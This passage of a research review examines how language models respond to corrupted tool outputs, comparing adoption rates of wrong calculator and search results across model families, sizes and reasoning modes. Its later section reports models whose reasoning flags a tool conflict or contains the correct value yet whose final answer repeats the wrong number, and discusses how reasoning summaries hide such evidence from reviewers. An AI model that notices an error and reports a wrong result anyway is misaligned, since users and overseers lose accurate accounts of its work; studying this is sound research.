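GPT-OSS-120B also copied wrong results at very different rates on different tests, so quoting a single rate for a model makes little sense. It used 8% of the wrong results on GSM8K and 100% on the chemistry questions. In Yang and colleagues' tests, which count copied final answers, its rate was 33.4% on GSM-Hard and 58.0% on single operations with small errors.

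### When a broken calculator is worse than none

In a pilot by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B scored 83.0% with a working calculator, 52.0% with empty feedback, and 14.0% with a corrupted calculator. If the model had noticed that the corrupted calculator was useless and ignored it, it would have done much better, scoring what it scores alone.

The wrong numbers eliminated the calculator's 31-point benefit and lowered the score by another 38 points. A model that gets nothing back has to do the sum itself, which Qwen2.5-7B managed on about half the problems. If it gets a wrong number, it has a value it can use in the next step without doing the sum.

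A model with 14% accuracy may have accepted fewer than 86% of the wrong numbers, because a word problem takes several calculations and one accepted error is usually enough to spoil the answer. For example, a model with an independent 50% chance of rejecting each wrong result would reject all three in a three-step problem only one time in eight, or 12.5%.

The pilot tested one model on 100 problems, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the corrupted calculator and the empty one. By the usual formula, the 95% confidence intervals are about 9% to 22% for the corrupted calculator and 42% to 62% for the empty one. The pilot is good evidence that a calculator can do net harm, but poor evidence about how often this happens or how large the harm usually is, because Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024 and the researchers tried only one kind of numerical fault.

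Their search experiments make it less likely that the result is specific to one weak model. GPT-4o, a much stronger model from the same year, scored 52.7 on a measure of answer overlap when its searches returned nothing useful, but 2.8 when they returned misleading text. The harm seems to depend on the fault lasting. When only the first search was misleading and later ones worked, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1, well above its score of 22.3 with no information.

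Yang and colleagues' figures suggest that current models also do worse with a broken interpreter than with no tool, although the paper doesn't make this comparison. A model's accuracy with the broken interpreter can't exceed 100% minus its adoption rate. With small errors, that ceiling is below the no-tool baseline for 12 of the 14 models, so those 12 must have done worse with the broken interpreter than alone. Average accuracy was at most 64.5% with the broken interpreter, compared with 85.3% unaided. For the other two models, Muse-Glimmer-30B and Gemma-4-12B, the ceiling is too high to tell. The baseline comes from a separate prompt, which is the method Zhang and colleagues object to, but differences in wording can't easily explain gaps of about 50 points, like those for the GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS models.

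None of this makes it a mistake to give a model a calculator, since real ones almost always work. The useful figure is how often a tool would have to fail before the model was better off without it. Let *W* be accuracy with a working tool, *N* accuracy with none and *B* accuracy with a broken one. If the tool is broken for a share *q* of problems and works for the rest, average accuracy is (1 − *q*)*W* + *qB*. This drops below *N* once

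*q* > (*W* − *N*) / (*W* − *B*).

For Qwen2.5-7B in the pilot, the threshold is (83 − 52) / (83 − 14), or about 45%, so the model should keep using the calculator unless it is broken on nearly half the problems. For GPT-5.4-nano on single operations, *W* is 99.7, *N* is 93.6 and *B* is at most 39.6, which puts the threshold at about 10% or lower. The tasks differ, so the two thresholds aren't strictly comparable, but much of the gap comes from GPT-5.4-nano's high accuracy without the tool. A model that is already good at arithmetic gains only a few points from a working calculator, and if it relies on the tool anyway, a fairly small share of faults cancels that gain.

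## Which wrong numbers do models catch?

Current models are fairly good at catching a wrong sign but much worse at catching a wrong size. In Yang and colleagues' small-error condition, models copied the corrupted number in 56.3% of runs when its sign was correct, but in only 14.7% when the software had flipped the sign.

| Model | Adoption, sign kept | Adoption, sign flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.7-flash | 16.7% | 0.0% |
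| Gemma-4-31B | 40.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 88.2% | 16.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.9% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 77.1% | 43.8% |
| All 14 models | 56.3% | 14.7% |

All 14 models copied fewer numbers with a flipped sign than with the right sign, but some were much better than others at catching flipped signs. Qwen3-30B copied more numbers with the right sign than any other model, yet it copied fewer than half as many with the wrong sign as GPT-5.4-nano did.

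A model with a low rate in the last column may still have given wrong answers. An answer that corrects only the sign normally counts as "neither", so some models may have caught the wrong sign but missed the wrong size. The published rates don't separate these cases from full corrections.

A sign check also depends on the model knowing the right sign. *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (2025) reports that when models subtract a larger number from a smaller one, they often get the size of the answer right but leave out the minus sign, even though their internal activations distinguish positive results from negative ones. A model that makes this mistake might not notice when a calculator drops a minus sign. Yang and colleagues' rates combine dropped and added minus signs, so they don't show whether one is harder to catch.

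### Errors of size

Making an error much larger helps less than flipping its sign. Adoption fell only from 35.5% with small errors to 24.5% with large ones.

That 24.5% includes flipped signs, and Yang and colleagues don't report the large-error results by sign, so we can only estimate how often models copied numbers with the right sign. If models rejected every flipped sign, they copied 49% of the numbers with the right sign. If they copied flipped signs as often as they did with small errors, the figure would be about 34%. So models probably copied between a third and a half of the numbers that had the right sign but a badly wrong size.

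At least 42 of GPT-5.4-nano's answers had the wrong sign and were also off by a factor of two or more. The model copied 492 corrupted numbers in its 900 runs with large errors, and only 450 of those 900 runs kept the sign. Gemini-3.7-flash copied only six corrupted numbers in this condition.

### From sums to logarithms

The type of calculation matters about as much as the type of error. The table below gives adoption rates for small errors, both positive and negative.

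| Operation | All 14 models | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemma-4-31B | Gemini-3.7-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 13.0% | 20.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Modulo | 15.8% | 19.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Division | 36.6% | 80.0% | 24.7% | 0.0% |
| Multiplication | 42.7% | 78.0% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| Powers | 48.0% | 50.0% | 48.0% | 32.0% |
| Logarithms | 57.1% | 100.0% | 42.0% | 16.0% |

Flipped signs don't explain the gap between addition and multiplication. Among wrong answers with the right sign, models copied 20.5% of sums and 64.4% of products. Modulo may rank low because many of the problems are trivial. When the first number is smaller than the second, which should happen about half the time, the remainder is the first number.

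GPT-OSS-120B copied the corrupted logarithm in all 150 of its runs. In about 75 of them, the interpreter returned a negative number for a logarithm that is positive. Its override rate on logarithms was also 100%, so it copied the wrong value even for logarithms it can solve without a tool.

The sign did affect which wrong powers GPT-OSS-120B copied. It copied exactly half of them, as it would if it copied every one with the right sign and rejected the rest. Its other results support this reading. It copied 167 numbers with a flipped sign in total, and about 75 of those were logarithms. At least 80 or so more were products and quotients, because it copied 117 wrong products and 120 wrong quotients, and only about 75 of each had the right sign. That leaves very few copied powers with a flipped sign.

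One possible reason is that a positive number raised to any power is positive, so a negative result is always wrong. Logarithms can be negative, so the model has to check the inputs to know whether a negative result is wrong. For example, the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5 must be positive because both numbers are above 1, but a result of −8.809 isn't obviously wrong.

Wrong powers seem very hard to catch when the sign is right. Gemma-4-31B never copied a flipped sign, so all 72 wrong powers it copied had the right sign. At most 78 runs included a wrong power with the right sign, so the model copied nearly all of them, although it copied no wrong sums. Even Gemini-3.7-flash copied 48 such powers, or more than 60%.

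Models copied 13.0% of wrong sums and 57.7% of wrong logarithms on problems they usually solve alone. These override rates don't support the idea that models copy most where they can't do the calculation. Powers are a partial exception, with an override rate of 43.8% against an adoption rate of 48.0%. The operations may differ more in how much work it takes to see that a result is wrong.

### Three quick checks

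Sun and colleagues suggest checking a result's sign, last digit and order of magnitude (roughly, its number of digits). Each check catches some errors and misses others, as these wrong answers to 120 × 131 show. The correct answer is 15,720.

| Calculator returns | Fault | Sign check | Last-digit check | Magnitude check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15,720 | sign flipped | catches | misses | misses |
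| 15,723 | last digit replaced | misses | catches | misses |
| 15,220 | middle digit replaced | misses | misses | misses |
| 157,720 | digit inserted | misses | misses | catches |
| 19,650 | increased by 25% | misses | misses | misses |
| 172,920 | multiplied by 11 | misses | misses | catches |

A closer estimate rules out 15,220 and 19,650, the two errors that pass all three checks. The answer must be slightly more than 120 × 130, which is 15,600.

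These checks are harder to apply to the problems that Yang and colleagues set. The sum 312.407 + 45.118 is easy to estimate as about 357, so a result that is 10% too high, 393.278, is clearly wrong. But the product of the same two numbers is about 14,095, and if the interpreter returns 15,505, an estimate of 300 × 45 = 13,500 is too rough to show that the result is wrong. Division, logarithms and powers usually produce endless decimals, so there is no last digit to check.

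You can check a logarithm's rough size, but it takes some work. Multiplying seven 2.5s together gives about 610, so the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5 must be slightly above 7, and 8.809 can't be right. In general, models copy the calculator's wrong answers most on operations that take more steps to check. Yang and colleagues didn't test whether the extra steps are the cause.

### Does the model compare digits or quantities?

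Sun and colleagues used an accept/reject task to study what makes an error noticeable. In this task, the model judges the calculator's output and doesn't have to give the answer. They showed their five models the 300 corrupted results along with 300 correct ones, so that a model couldn't score well by rejecting everything. They compared how often the models rejected different kinds of wrong number.

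The researchers measured the distance between the wrong number and the right one in two ways. Numerical distance is the difference between the two values. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one into the other.

| Change | Numerical distance | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| 123 to −123 | 246 | 1 |
| 123 to 119 | 4 | 2 |

Rejection rates rose with edit distance but not with numerical distance. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that models match memorised strings of digits rather than reason about quantities.

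GPT-4 and Gemini-1.5 found flipped signs the easiest errors to spot, which doesn't fit this explanation well. A flipped sign changes only one character, so it should be among the hardest. Flipped signs were also the only errors that didn't sharply lower these two models' accuracy when they had to give the answer themselves. GPT-3.5 and Command-R were best at catching inserted or missing digits, and Command-R+ at catching a wrong last digit. Most of the models caught a wrong last digit more often than a wrong digit elsewhere, although both are one-character changes.

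The study also measures numerical distance as an absolute difference, but an error of 1,000 is enormous if the answer is 25 and negligible if it is 500 million. The largest differences mostly occur on the largest answers, where models rejected the fewest errors. Numerical distance could therefore look unimportant even if models respond to the size of an error relative to the answer. Inserting several digits changes both the string and the relative size of the error, so it is hard to tell which change models respond to.

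Later work suggests that models use both numerical distance and edit distance. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. Numerical distance on a logarithmic scale, which reflects ratios, explained about 61% of the variation in the ratings. Edit distance explained about 21%, and the two together explained about 73%. Replacing the logarithmic scale with plain differences lowered the combined figure to 57%, which supports the objection to Sun and colleagues' measure.

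Rating similarity is a different task from spotting an error, though, and some systems do rely more on digits than on values. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) examines models that convert text into lists of numbers, mainly so that software can search it by meaning. Even recent ones track the overlap between digit strings more closely than the difference between the numbers' values.

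In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found a mechanism that could make a model rely on digits. They gave four small models worked solutions to single-digit sums, some with mistakes such as 5 + 8 = 16, and traced which internal components led the models to call a solution invalid. The most important components check whether the numbers written in the solution match. They act in the middle layers, before the later layers have finished computing the sum. When the researchers fed activity from later layers back into earlier ones, the models caught many more errors.

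If larger models check numbers this way, they would catch a wrong calculator result more easily after writing out their own answer, because they could then compare the two numbers. But these models had at most 3.8 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training), and the sums were very simple, so this is only a possible explanation for larger models' behaviour.

Yang and colleagues' design can't answer the question, because scaling a number usually changes most of its digits. A 2% error turns 7.047 into 7.188, which changes three digits, while a 25% error turns it into 8.809, which changes four. Their results do show that changing most of the digits isn't enough to make an error obvious, since a model can only notice wrong digits if it has some idea of what they should be.

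### Harder problems hide more errors

In Sun and colleagues' tests, all five models rejected far fewer wrong results when the correct answer was above a million. The cause may be multiplication rather than the size of the answer. The questions used three numbers of at most 1,000 and two operations, so an answer that large nearly always comes from multiplying all three numbers. The drop could therefore have the same cause as the gap Yang and colleagues found between products and sums. Sun and colleagues point out that large numbers in a question don't necessarily make it hard, since (1000 − 998) × 2 is easier than 10 × 11 × 12.

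The researchers also grouped the problems by how much help each model had needed to solve them without a calculator. Models caught errors most often on problems they had solved given only the question, and less often on those that had required step-by-step reasoning or worked examples. GPT-4, Gemini-1.5 and Command-R+ still rejected most of the wrong results on problems they never solved. This is possible because a quick check doesn't require the full answer. The smaller models missed many of those errors.

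People also miss plausible errors. In *When calculators lie* (LaCour, Cantú and Davis, 2019), college students used an on-screen calculator that added 15% to two of its answers. For 1,994 minus 1,942 it showed 60 instead of 52, and 20 of the 94 students who used it corrected the answer or entered the calculation again. For 6,766 divided by 12 it showed 648 instead of 563.83, and only 8 of 109 reacted. Students with better number skills were more likely to react. Two problems are too few to say much about difficulty.

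In follow-up experiments with 120% errors and wrong signs, students were also more likely to become suspicious when the problem described a real situation. A similar effect might help explain why models copy fewer wrong numbers in word problems.

In both main model studies, stronger models are good at catching a flipped sign, and errors are easier to miss when the calculation is hard. But the studies' rates aren't comparable, because the tasks differ. In the accept/reject task, a model is asked to evaluate the result and can reject a number without knowing the right one. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, it has to produce an answer, and nothing in the prompt suggests that the interpreter might be wrong.

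The studies also used different kinds of errors. Only Sun and colleagues changed individual digits. Zhang and colleagues used only shifts of about 10%, so their pilot can't show which kinds of errors models notice more easily. None of the three studies tested whether a current model with a real tool would notice a single wrong digit, such as 15,220 instead of 15,720 for 120 × 131.

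## Do larger models and reasoning models resist better?

In 2024, larger models clearly resisted a broken calculator better. Among the 2026 models, size matters less than family (the line of models a company builds together). Reasoning at length helps in the one family where researchers have compared it directly, though not with every kind of error.

### The 2024 pattern

Sun and colleagues first tested their five models with a plain prompt and no warning about the calculator. The two models they class as smaller, Command-R and GPT-3.5, got 16% and 23% of the answers right. The other three models got between 57% and 84%.

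| Model (2024) | Plain prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Reasoning and five worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-R | 16% | 29% | 11% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23% | 46% | 87% |
| Command-R+ | 57% | 60% | 71% |
| GPT-4 | 76% | 86% | 90% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 84% | 93% | 94% |

Weak arithmetic explains only part of the gap. GPT-3.5 did better than Command-R+ without a tool, but got fewer than half as many answers right as Command-R+ with the broken calculator. The two smaller models kept about a quarter of their best no-tool score, while the other three kept between 73% and 93%.

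Chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, raised all five scores. Adding worked examples then brought GPT-3.5 almost level with GPT-4. So GPT-3.5 could do most of these sums, even though it scored only 23% without these prompt changes. But the examples lowered Command-R's score from 29% to 11%.

The comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mostly shows that the better models of 2024 resisted more. It is hard to credit size alone for the pattern, because the two models also differed in many other ways.

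### Four pairs from 2026

Yang and colleagues included four pairs among the models they tested, each from a single family, which allow a somewhat cleaner comparison. The numbers in most of the names give the size in billions of parameters. In the GPT-5.4 pair, nano is the smaller model. The table shows adoption rates for small errors, with the smaller model first.

| Pair | All small errors | Sign kept | Sign flipped |
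|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 30B and 235B | 52.2% → 37.9% | 88.2% → 66.4% | 16.2% → 9.3% |
| GPT-5.4, nano and mini | 60.4% → 48.8% | 77.1% → 75.1% | 43.8% → 22.4% |
| Gemma-4, 12B and 31B | 21.0% → 20.4% | 40.7% → 40.9% | 1.3% → 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS, 20B and 120B | 54.6% → 58.0% | 76.9% → 78.9% | 32.2% → 37.1% |

The larger model copied clearly fewer wrong numbers in two of the four pairs. In the GPT-5.4 pair, nearly all of the improvement came from flipped signs, which are easier to catch. When the sign was right, only the Qwen pair differed by more than two points. A larger model may therefore reject more absurd results without being better at spotting plausible errors.

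Even in the Qwen pair, size helped most on the easier operations. Adoption fell from 36.7% to 11.3% for addition and from 47.3% to 20.0% for modulo, but only from 66.0% to 62.7% for logarithms. In the other three pairs, the larger model copied more wrong logarithms than the smaller one. For example, GPT-5.4-mini copied 98.7% of them and GPT-5.4-nano copied 89.3%.

The larger GPT-OSS model's worse result may come from how the rate is defined. If GPT-OSS-20B skipped the broken interpreter as often as it skipped a working one, it copied about 66% of the wrong outputs it saw, more than the larger model's 58.0%. The larger model may have sometimes skipped the tool too, so the safest reading is that size made little difference.

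*Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) covers seven models on tasks that include school and competition mathematics, and reports that conflicts between a model and its tool are much rarer above about 70 billion parameters. This doesn't show that larger models resist better, because it measures how often the model's own answer differs from the tool's, not which answer the model then follows. A larger model gets more answers right by itself, so it will disagree less with a tool that works, but would disagree more with a broken calculator.

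### Family against size

The differences between model families are much larger. Yang and colleagues tested four models from Google (two Gemini and two Gemma) and four from OpenAI (two GPT-5.4 and two GPT-OSS). When the calculator's error was small, the Google models copied its wrong answer between 8.3% and 23.8% of the time, and the OpenAI models between 48.8% and 60.4%.

Word problems show the same pattern. On GSM-Hard, Gemma-4-12B and GPT-OSS-120B score almost the same without a tool, 73.0% and 73.8%. With the broken interpreter, Gemma copied its output 1.7% of the time, while GPT-OSS, which is ten times larger, copied it 33.4% of the time.

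Muse-Glimmer-30B is the clearest case of resistance that size doesn't explain. On single operations, it copied the calculator's wrong answer 4.9% of the time, while Qwen3-30B, which has about as many parameters, did so 52.2% of the time. The thinking version of Qwen3-235B, nearly eight times Muse's size, copied 19.2%. When the wrong number had the right sign, Muse still copied only 6.9%. Some of Muse's lead could come from skipping the interpreter.

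Muse is less resistant to errors from other tools, though. When the same researchers corrupted web search results with plausible wrong answers, it adopted 67.7% of them, almost exactly the average for the 14 models. It also adopted 49.9% of false claims from a sub-agent, compared with an average of 40.1%. Gemma-4-12B shows a similar split, adopting 21.0% of wrong answers from the interpreter and 78.9% from search. Both models' resistance seems to be specific to arithmetic. They may be doing the sums themselves, but the adoption rates can't confirm that.

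Companies also mostly don't publish how training differs between model families, so these comparisons don't identify which part of the training matters.

The exact order of the models may also depend on the prompt. *MemToC* (2026), which tests how models handle conflicts between a tool and their own answers, found that the ranking of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters changed with the prompt's wording and the way it presented the information. The paper concludes that deference to tools isn't a stable property of a model.

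Yang and colleagues' results partly support this. They also ran six of their models with three other prompts, each adding an instruction about conflicting results. One of these prompts reversed the order of the two GPT-5.4 models, with nano copying 31.3% and mini 41.3%. But Muse had the lowest rate of the six under all four prompts, and Gemma-4-31B the second lowest. The big gaps between families therefore seem fairly reliable, though a ten-point gap between two models may not hold if the prompt is reworded.

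### What thinking adds

The best evidence on reasoning comes from two Qwen models that have both ordinary and "thinking" versions. When the calculator's errors were small, the thinking version copied them less often, by 12.8 points for the 30B model and 18.7 points for the 235B model.

| Model | Small errors, ordinary → thinking | Large errors, ordinary → thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 52.2% → 39.4% | 26.8% → 30.9% |
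| Qwen3-235B | 37.9% → 19.2% | 20.4% → 9.8% |

With large errors, thinking roughly halved the rate for the 235B model but gave no clear gain for the 30B model. The smaller model's rate rose by 4.1 points, though this could easily be chance (*p* = 0.08). The lack of a clear gain is strange, because large errors should be the easiest to catch with a little extra thought. Yang and colleagues don't explain it.

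Thinking helped the 235B model on harder operations, where size had helped less. Its adoption rate fell from 37.3% to 6.0% for division, from 47.3% to 15.3% for multiplication and from 62.7% to 29.3% for logarithms, but only from 48.7% to 45.3% for powers. Thinking may help by giving the model room to work out the answer and compare it with the tool's. This explains the results for powers less well, because the thinking version copied 46.7% of wrong powers even on problems it could solve alone.

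Thinking versions are also better at arithmetic, but that doesn't explain the whole improvement. The override rate with small errors, which counts only problems that each version can solve unaided, also fell from 52.2% to 37.0% for the 30B model and from 34.0% to 17.0% for the 235B model. The two versions also differ in training, so the comparison can't show that longer reasoning by itself caused the drop. A better test would vary the amount of reasoning within one model, but Yang and colleagues used a single setting for each.

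Reasoning does not guarantee that a model will resist a wrong answer. The GPT-5.4 and Gemini models all ran at "medium" reasoning effort, yet GPT-5.4-mini copied the calculator's wrong answer 48.8% of the time and Gemini-3.7-flash copied it 8.3% of the time.

Chain of thought can lower accuracy when the reasoning is poor. In Sun and colleagues' 2024 accept/reject task, it raised GPT-4's accuracy from 92% to 96% and Gemini-1.5's from 92% to 95%, but lowered the scores of the other three models, with Command-R+ dropping from 83% to 73%. Most mistakes with chain of thought were rejections of *correct* results, because the model had miscopied the equation into its reasoning and then solved the wrong problem. This fits the Qwen results, in which the larger model gained more from thinking, though one pair of models is weak evidence for a general rule.

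### A tool that larger models trusted more

In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) report the opposite trend, with larger models deferring more to their tool. The tool was a graph neural network, a program that classifies items partly by the links between them. The task was to sort research papers into 40 subject areas, using a citation network of 169,000 papers.

Four sizes of Qwen2.5 each received a paper's title and abstract. Each model could request the network's prediction of the paper's subject and a separate score indicating when that prediction was likely to be wrong. The experiment measured how often each model's final answer matched the network's prediction.

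The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, rarely made a valid tool call. Among the others, agreement with the network rose from 60% at 1.5 billion parameters to 97% at 3 billion and 98% at 7 billion. In 83% of cases, the largest model made exactly one call, accepted the predicted subject and did not check the warning score.

There are several reasons to doubt that this trend carries over to broken calculators:

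- The network was not broken. Depending on the group of papers, it was right 30%, 44% or 71% of the time, while the largest model without a graph tool managed 16%, 20% and 42%. Deferring was usually the better bet. With a broken calculator, the tool is always wrong and current models can mostly do the sum.
- Low agreement in the 1.5-billion model wasn't scepticism. Its accuracy was 12 to 28 points below the network's, so its departures from the tool were often mistakes. Part of the rise in agreement is simply models becoming competent enough to report what the tool returned.
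- A paper's subject is partly a judgement, and a model has no procedure that settles it. A product or a logarithm has one answer that the model can work out.
- Nearly all of the rise came between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The smallest model of stated size in the interpreter experiment has 12 billion.

Model family also mattered in this study. With the same English prompt, Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the network 98% of the time, OLMo-2-7B 60% and Mistral-7B 53%. Disagreeing more often did not make OLMo-2-7B and Mistral-7B more accurate than the network. Their accuracy was 36% and 32%, against 49% for the network alone.

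Wang and Vemuri also argue that deference hurts a stronger model more, because it has better alternatives to give up. In their main example, which uses papers that mostly link to others on the same subject, a 7-billion-parameter model that could look up the neighbours' subjects scored 81%, against 71% for one that used the network. This is less convincing than it sounds, because these were separate setups and the model with the network didn't have the lookup tool, so it can't have ignored that tool. The general point still holds for arithmetic, since if two models copy a calculator's wrong answers equally often, the one that is better at sums throws away more correct answers.

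### The missing test on frontier models

The largest gap in the evidence is on frontier models, the most capable available. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, but only on web search, asking each of 90 questions once per condition. Newer models are now more capable than all four.

These models adopted 48.9% to 59.3% of the plausible wrong search results they were given, and 33.3% to 40.0% on questions they had answered correctly without a tool. Both ranges are below the averages for the 14 main models, which were 68.0% and 56.4% on the full set of 418 questions. The much cheaper Gemini-3.7-flash did better still, adopting 41.1% of wrong results overall. Size may also help within the GPT-5.4 family, where nano adopted 83.4%, mini 72.0% and the full model 52.0%, although the full model answered only the 90-question subset.

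Across the 14 models tested on both, adoption rates for search and for the interpreter have a correlation of about 0.64, so models that adopt bad search results more often also tend to adopt wrong calculations more often. But there are large exceptions, such as Muse and GPT-5.4-mini, which are about four points apart on search and 44 points apart on arithmetic. A frontier model with a 50% adoption rate on search could plausibly have almost any rate on the interpreter test.

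*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* tested Claude models on school word problems. In its 30-problem pilot, Claude Sonnet 5 got every problem right, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-OSS-120B each got 28. All three used few of the wrong calculator results in the larger test that followed. But GPT-OSS-120B copied more than half of the wrong numbers on the harder sums set by Yang and colleagues, so school word problems are evidently too easy to separate a model that resists from one that doesn't.

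The faults in that test were also temporary, as they were in the small Claude experiment by Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi. A model can cope with an occasional fault and still fail when the fault persists. Zhang and colleagues found this when they had GPT-4o look up answers in a Wikipedia-like collection of pages. It was fairly robust when only the first result was misleading, but its performance collapsed when all of them were. They did not give GPT-4o the broken calculator, and they note that testing one company's model on one task can't establish a trend across frontier systems. A simple way to fill the gap would be to give Claude Opus 4.8 or the full GPT-5.4 the same 300 problems with the same lasting fault.

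## Do models notice the error and report it anyway?

Some models do. The best evidence comes from two Qwen models whose full reasoning is readable. When they copied a wrong number from the interpreter, their reasoning usually already included a note of a problem with a tool output, and in most cases it also contained the correct answer. There is less evidence for other models, partly because some companies release only summaries of the reasoning.

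Suppose the interpreter returns 8.809 for the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5. A model can notice the error, work out the correct answer of 7.047, or tell the user that the tool seems broken, and it can do any of these without the others. If it sees that the answer must be just above 7, it has detected the error but doesn't yet have the answer. If it replaces 8.809 with 7.047 without comment, the user gets the right number but doesn't learn that the tool is faulty. If it reports 8.809 and adds that its own calculation disagreed, it has copied the wrong number but disclosed the conflict. The adoption rate depends only on the final number, so this last model counts the same as one that noticed nothing.

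### Judging a result without giving an answer

In the accept/reject task designed by Sun and colleagues, the model only judges the calculator's result, so the task measures error detection alone. Half of the 600 results are wrong, so a model that guesses or always gives the same verdict scores about 50%.

| Model (2024) | Accept/reject score, no warning | Wrong results rejected, at least | Right answers when asked to solve |
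|---|---|---|---|
| Command-R | 62% | 24% | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 | 79% | 58% | 23% |
| Command-R+ | 83% | 66% | 57% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 84% | 76% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 92% | 84% | 84% |

The third column is calculated from the second. If *a* is the share of right results that a model accepts and *r* is the share of wrong results that it rejects, its score is (*a* + *r*)/2. Since *a* can't exceed 100%, *r* must be at least (2 × score) − 100%. For the last column, the model was given the same 300 wrong results but was asked to solve the problem instead of judging the calculator.

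The gap is widest for GPT-3.5, which rejected at least 58% of the wrong results but gave the right answer only 23% of the time. It could solve most of these problems without a tool, so weak arithmetic can't be the main reason. More likely, the model checks a result when asked to judge it but often doesn't when asked for an answer. The option to reject is also a hint that the result may be wrong. These scores therefore show what a model can detect when asked, which may be much more than it notices in ordinary use.

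The two smaller models, GPT-3.5 and Command-R, mostly erred by accepting wrong results. When warned that the calculator could be wrong, they rejected many correct results instead. For Command-R, the warning changed the kind of mistake more than the number. It scored 62% without a warning, 64% with a simple disclaimer, and 60% with a checklist of things to verify.

One would expect this from a model that can't check the calculation well. The warning indicates that errors are more likely but doesn't help the model find them, so the model becomes more likely to reject any result. GPT-3.5 rose from 79% to 86% with the warning, which may therefore have also prompted some checking. The three larger models made the two kinds of mistake at similar rates.

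### What the reasoning contains

Yang and colleagues looked for signs that models noticed the error when the prompt gave no hint of a fault. They examined the reasoning attached to each final answer in the small-error runs where six models had copied a wrong number.

A separate language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, judged these texts. Its input was the question, the correct and corrupted numbers, the tool's outputs and the reasoning, but not the final answer. It marked a "conflict" if the reasoning explicitly described a tool output as wrong, suspicious, or inconsistent with another belief or calculation. It also marked whether the correct value appeared anywhere in the reasoning.

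| Model | Runs that copied a wrong number | Runs with readable reasoning | Mentions a conflict | Mentions the correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B (thinking) | 355 | 355 | 87.9% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 173 | 173 | 96.0% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 544 | 499 | 13.8% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 439 | 368 | 4.1% | 0.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 214 | 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini-3.7-flash | 75 | 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

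In 259 of its 900 small-error runs (29%), the smaller Qwen model had the correct value in its reasoning but copied a wrong one. Unlike the override rate, this figure counts runs that contain both the right answer and the wrong one.

The correct value counts even if the model dismissed it, for example by deciding its own calculation must be wrong. So these runs show that the model often had the right number available when it answered, but not that it believed one number and reported another.

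The conflict figures are probably somewhat higher than the rate at which the models noticed the error. The label also covers remarks about formatting, rounding or code execution, which may have nothing to do with the wrong number. Three people checked the judge on 403 traces from the two Qwen models, all from the web-search task. They agreed with about 84% of the conflicts it had marked, and it missed very few of the conflicts they found. If it over-marked the arithmetic traces as much, the smaller Qwen model mentioned a conflict in roughly three quarters of its copied answers rather than 88%.

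A bigger limitation is that the analysis covers only runs in which the model copied the wrong number. A thinking model might also express doubts about correct outputs, in which case mentioning a conflict would be weaker evidence that it had noticed an error. The figures also don't show whether a model that notices a conflict is more likely to reject the number. Answering that would require the same analysis of runs in which the model rejected the wrong number.

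The GPT figures look completely different, but they may not measure the same thing. Qwen's full reasoning is available, while OpenAI and Google provide only summaries through their APIs. A summary can easily leave out a passing doubt or an intermediate number, so it is unclear from these data whether the GPT models noticed far fewer errors or their summaries omitted the evidence.

The analysis also leaves out reasoning before the final response. A model might notice a problem after its first call, rerun the code, get the same wrong number and then write a short final thought that doesn't mention any doubt. This could lower the figures for any of the six models.

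The Gemini percentages are close to useless because only three of 214 runs for one model and five of 75 for the other had a readable summary. The exact 95% confidence interval for two out of three is 9% to 99%.

GPT-OSS-20B would be a better test of OpenAI's models because anyone can download and run it. Yang and colleagues recorded its intermediate reasoning for another experiment but didn't include it among these six models.

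When the two Qwen models copied a wrong fact from a web search, they mentioned a conflict in 49.9% and 59.3% of runs but the correct value in only 17.6% and 28.5%. The difference from the arithmetic runs makes sense, since a model can work out a product or a logarithm in its reasoning but has to remember a fact. This also makes copying a wrong result harder to excuse in the arithmetic runs.

### Extra tool calls

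Yang and colleagues also found that nearly every model called the interpreter more often, on average, when its outputs were corrupted than when they were correct. The increase was larger than for web search. Because tool calls can be counted without reading a model's reasoning, this gives some evidence that even models with hidden reasoning notice the error.

The evidence is indirect, though. A model may call the tool again because it doubts the number, or because the output has an odd format or doesn't fit the next step. The averages also combine runs in which the model eventually rejected the number with runs in which it copied the number, and most of the extra calls may have come from the runs in which it rejected the number.

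The calculator also returns the same wrong number when a calculation is repeated, so some of the copied answers may come from models that noticed the error, repeated the calculation to check it, and then accepted the result. The call counts alone can't show how many.

### Signals inside the model

Researchers can also look for signs of error detection in a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. They usually use a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. They choose the weights so that the total separates two groups of examples as well as possible.

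Yang and colleagues trained probes on Qwen3-30B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B to distinguish runs in which the model accepted a correct result from runs in which it copied a corrupted one, with a small or large error. They took the activations immediately after the first tool output, before the model wrote anything else. The model accepted the tool's number in both groups, so the probe couldn't succeed just by predicting whether the model would reject it.

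They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen corrupted run a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one:

AUROC = P(*s*<sub>corrupted</sub> > *s*<sub>correct</sub>)

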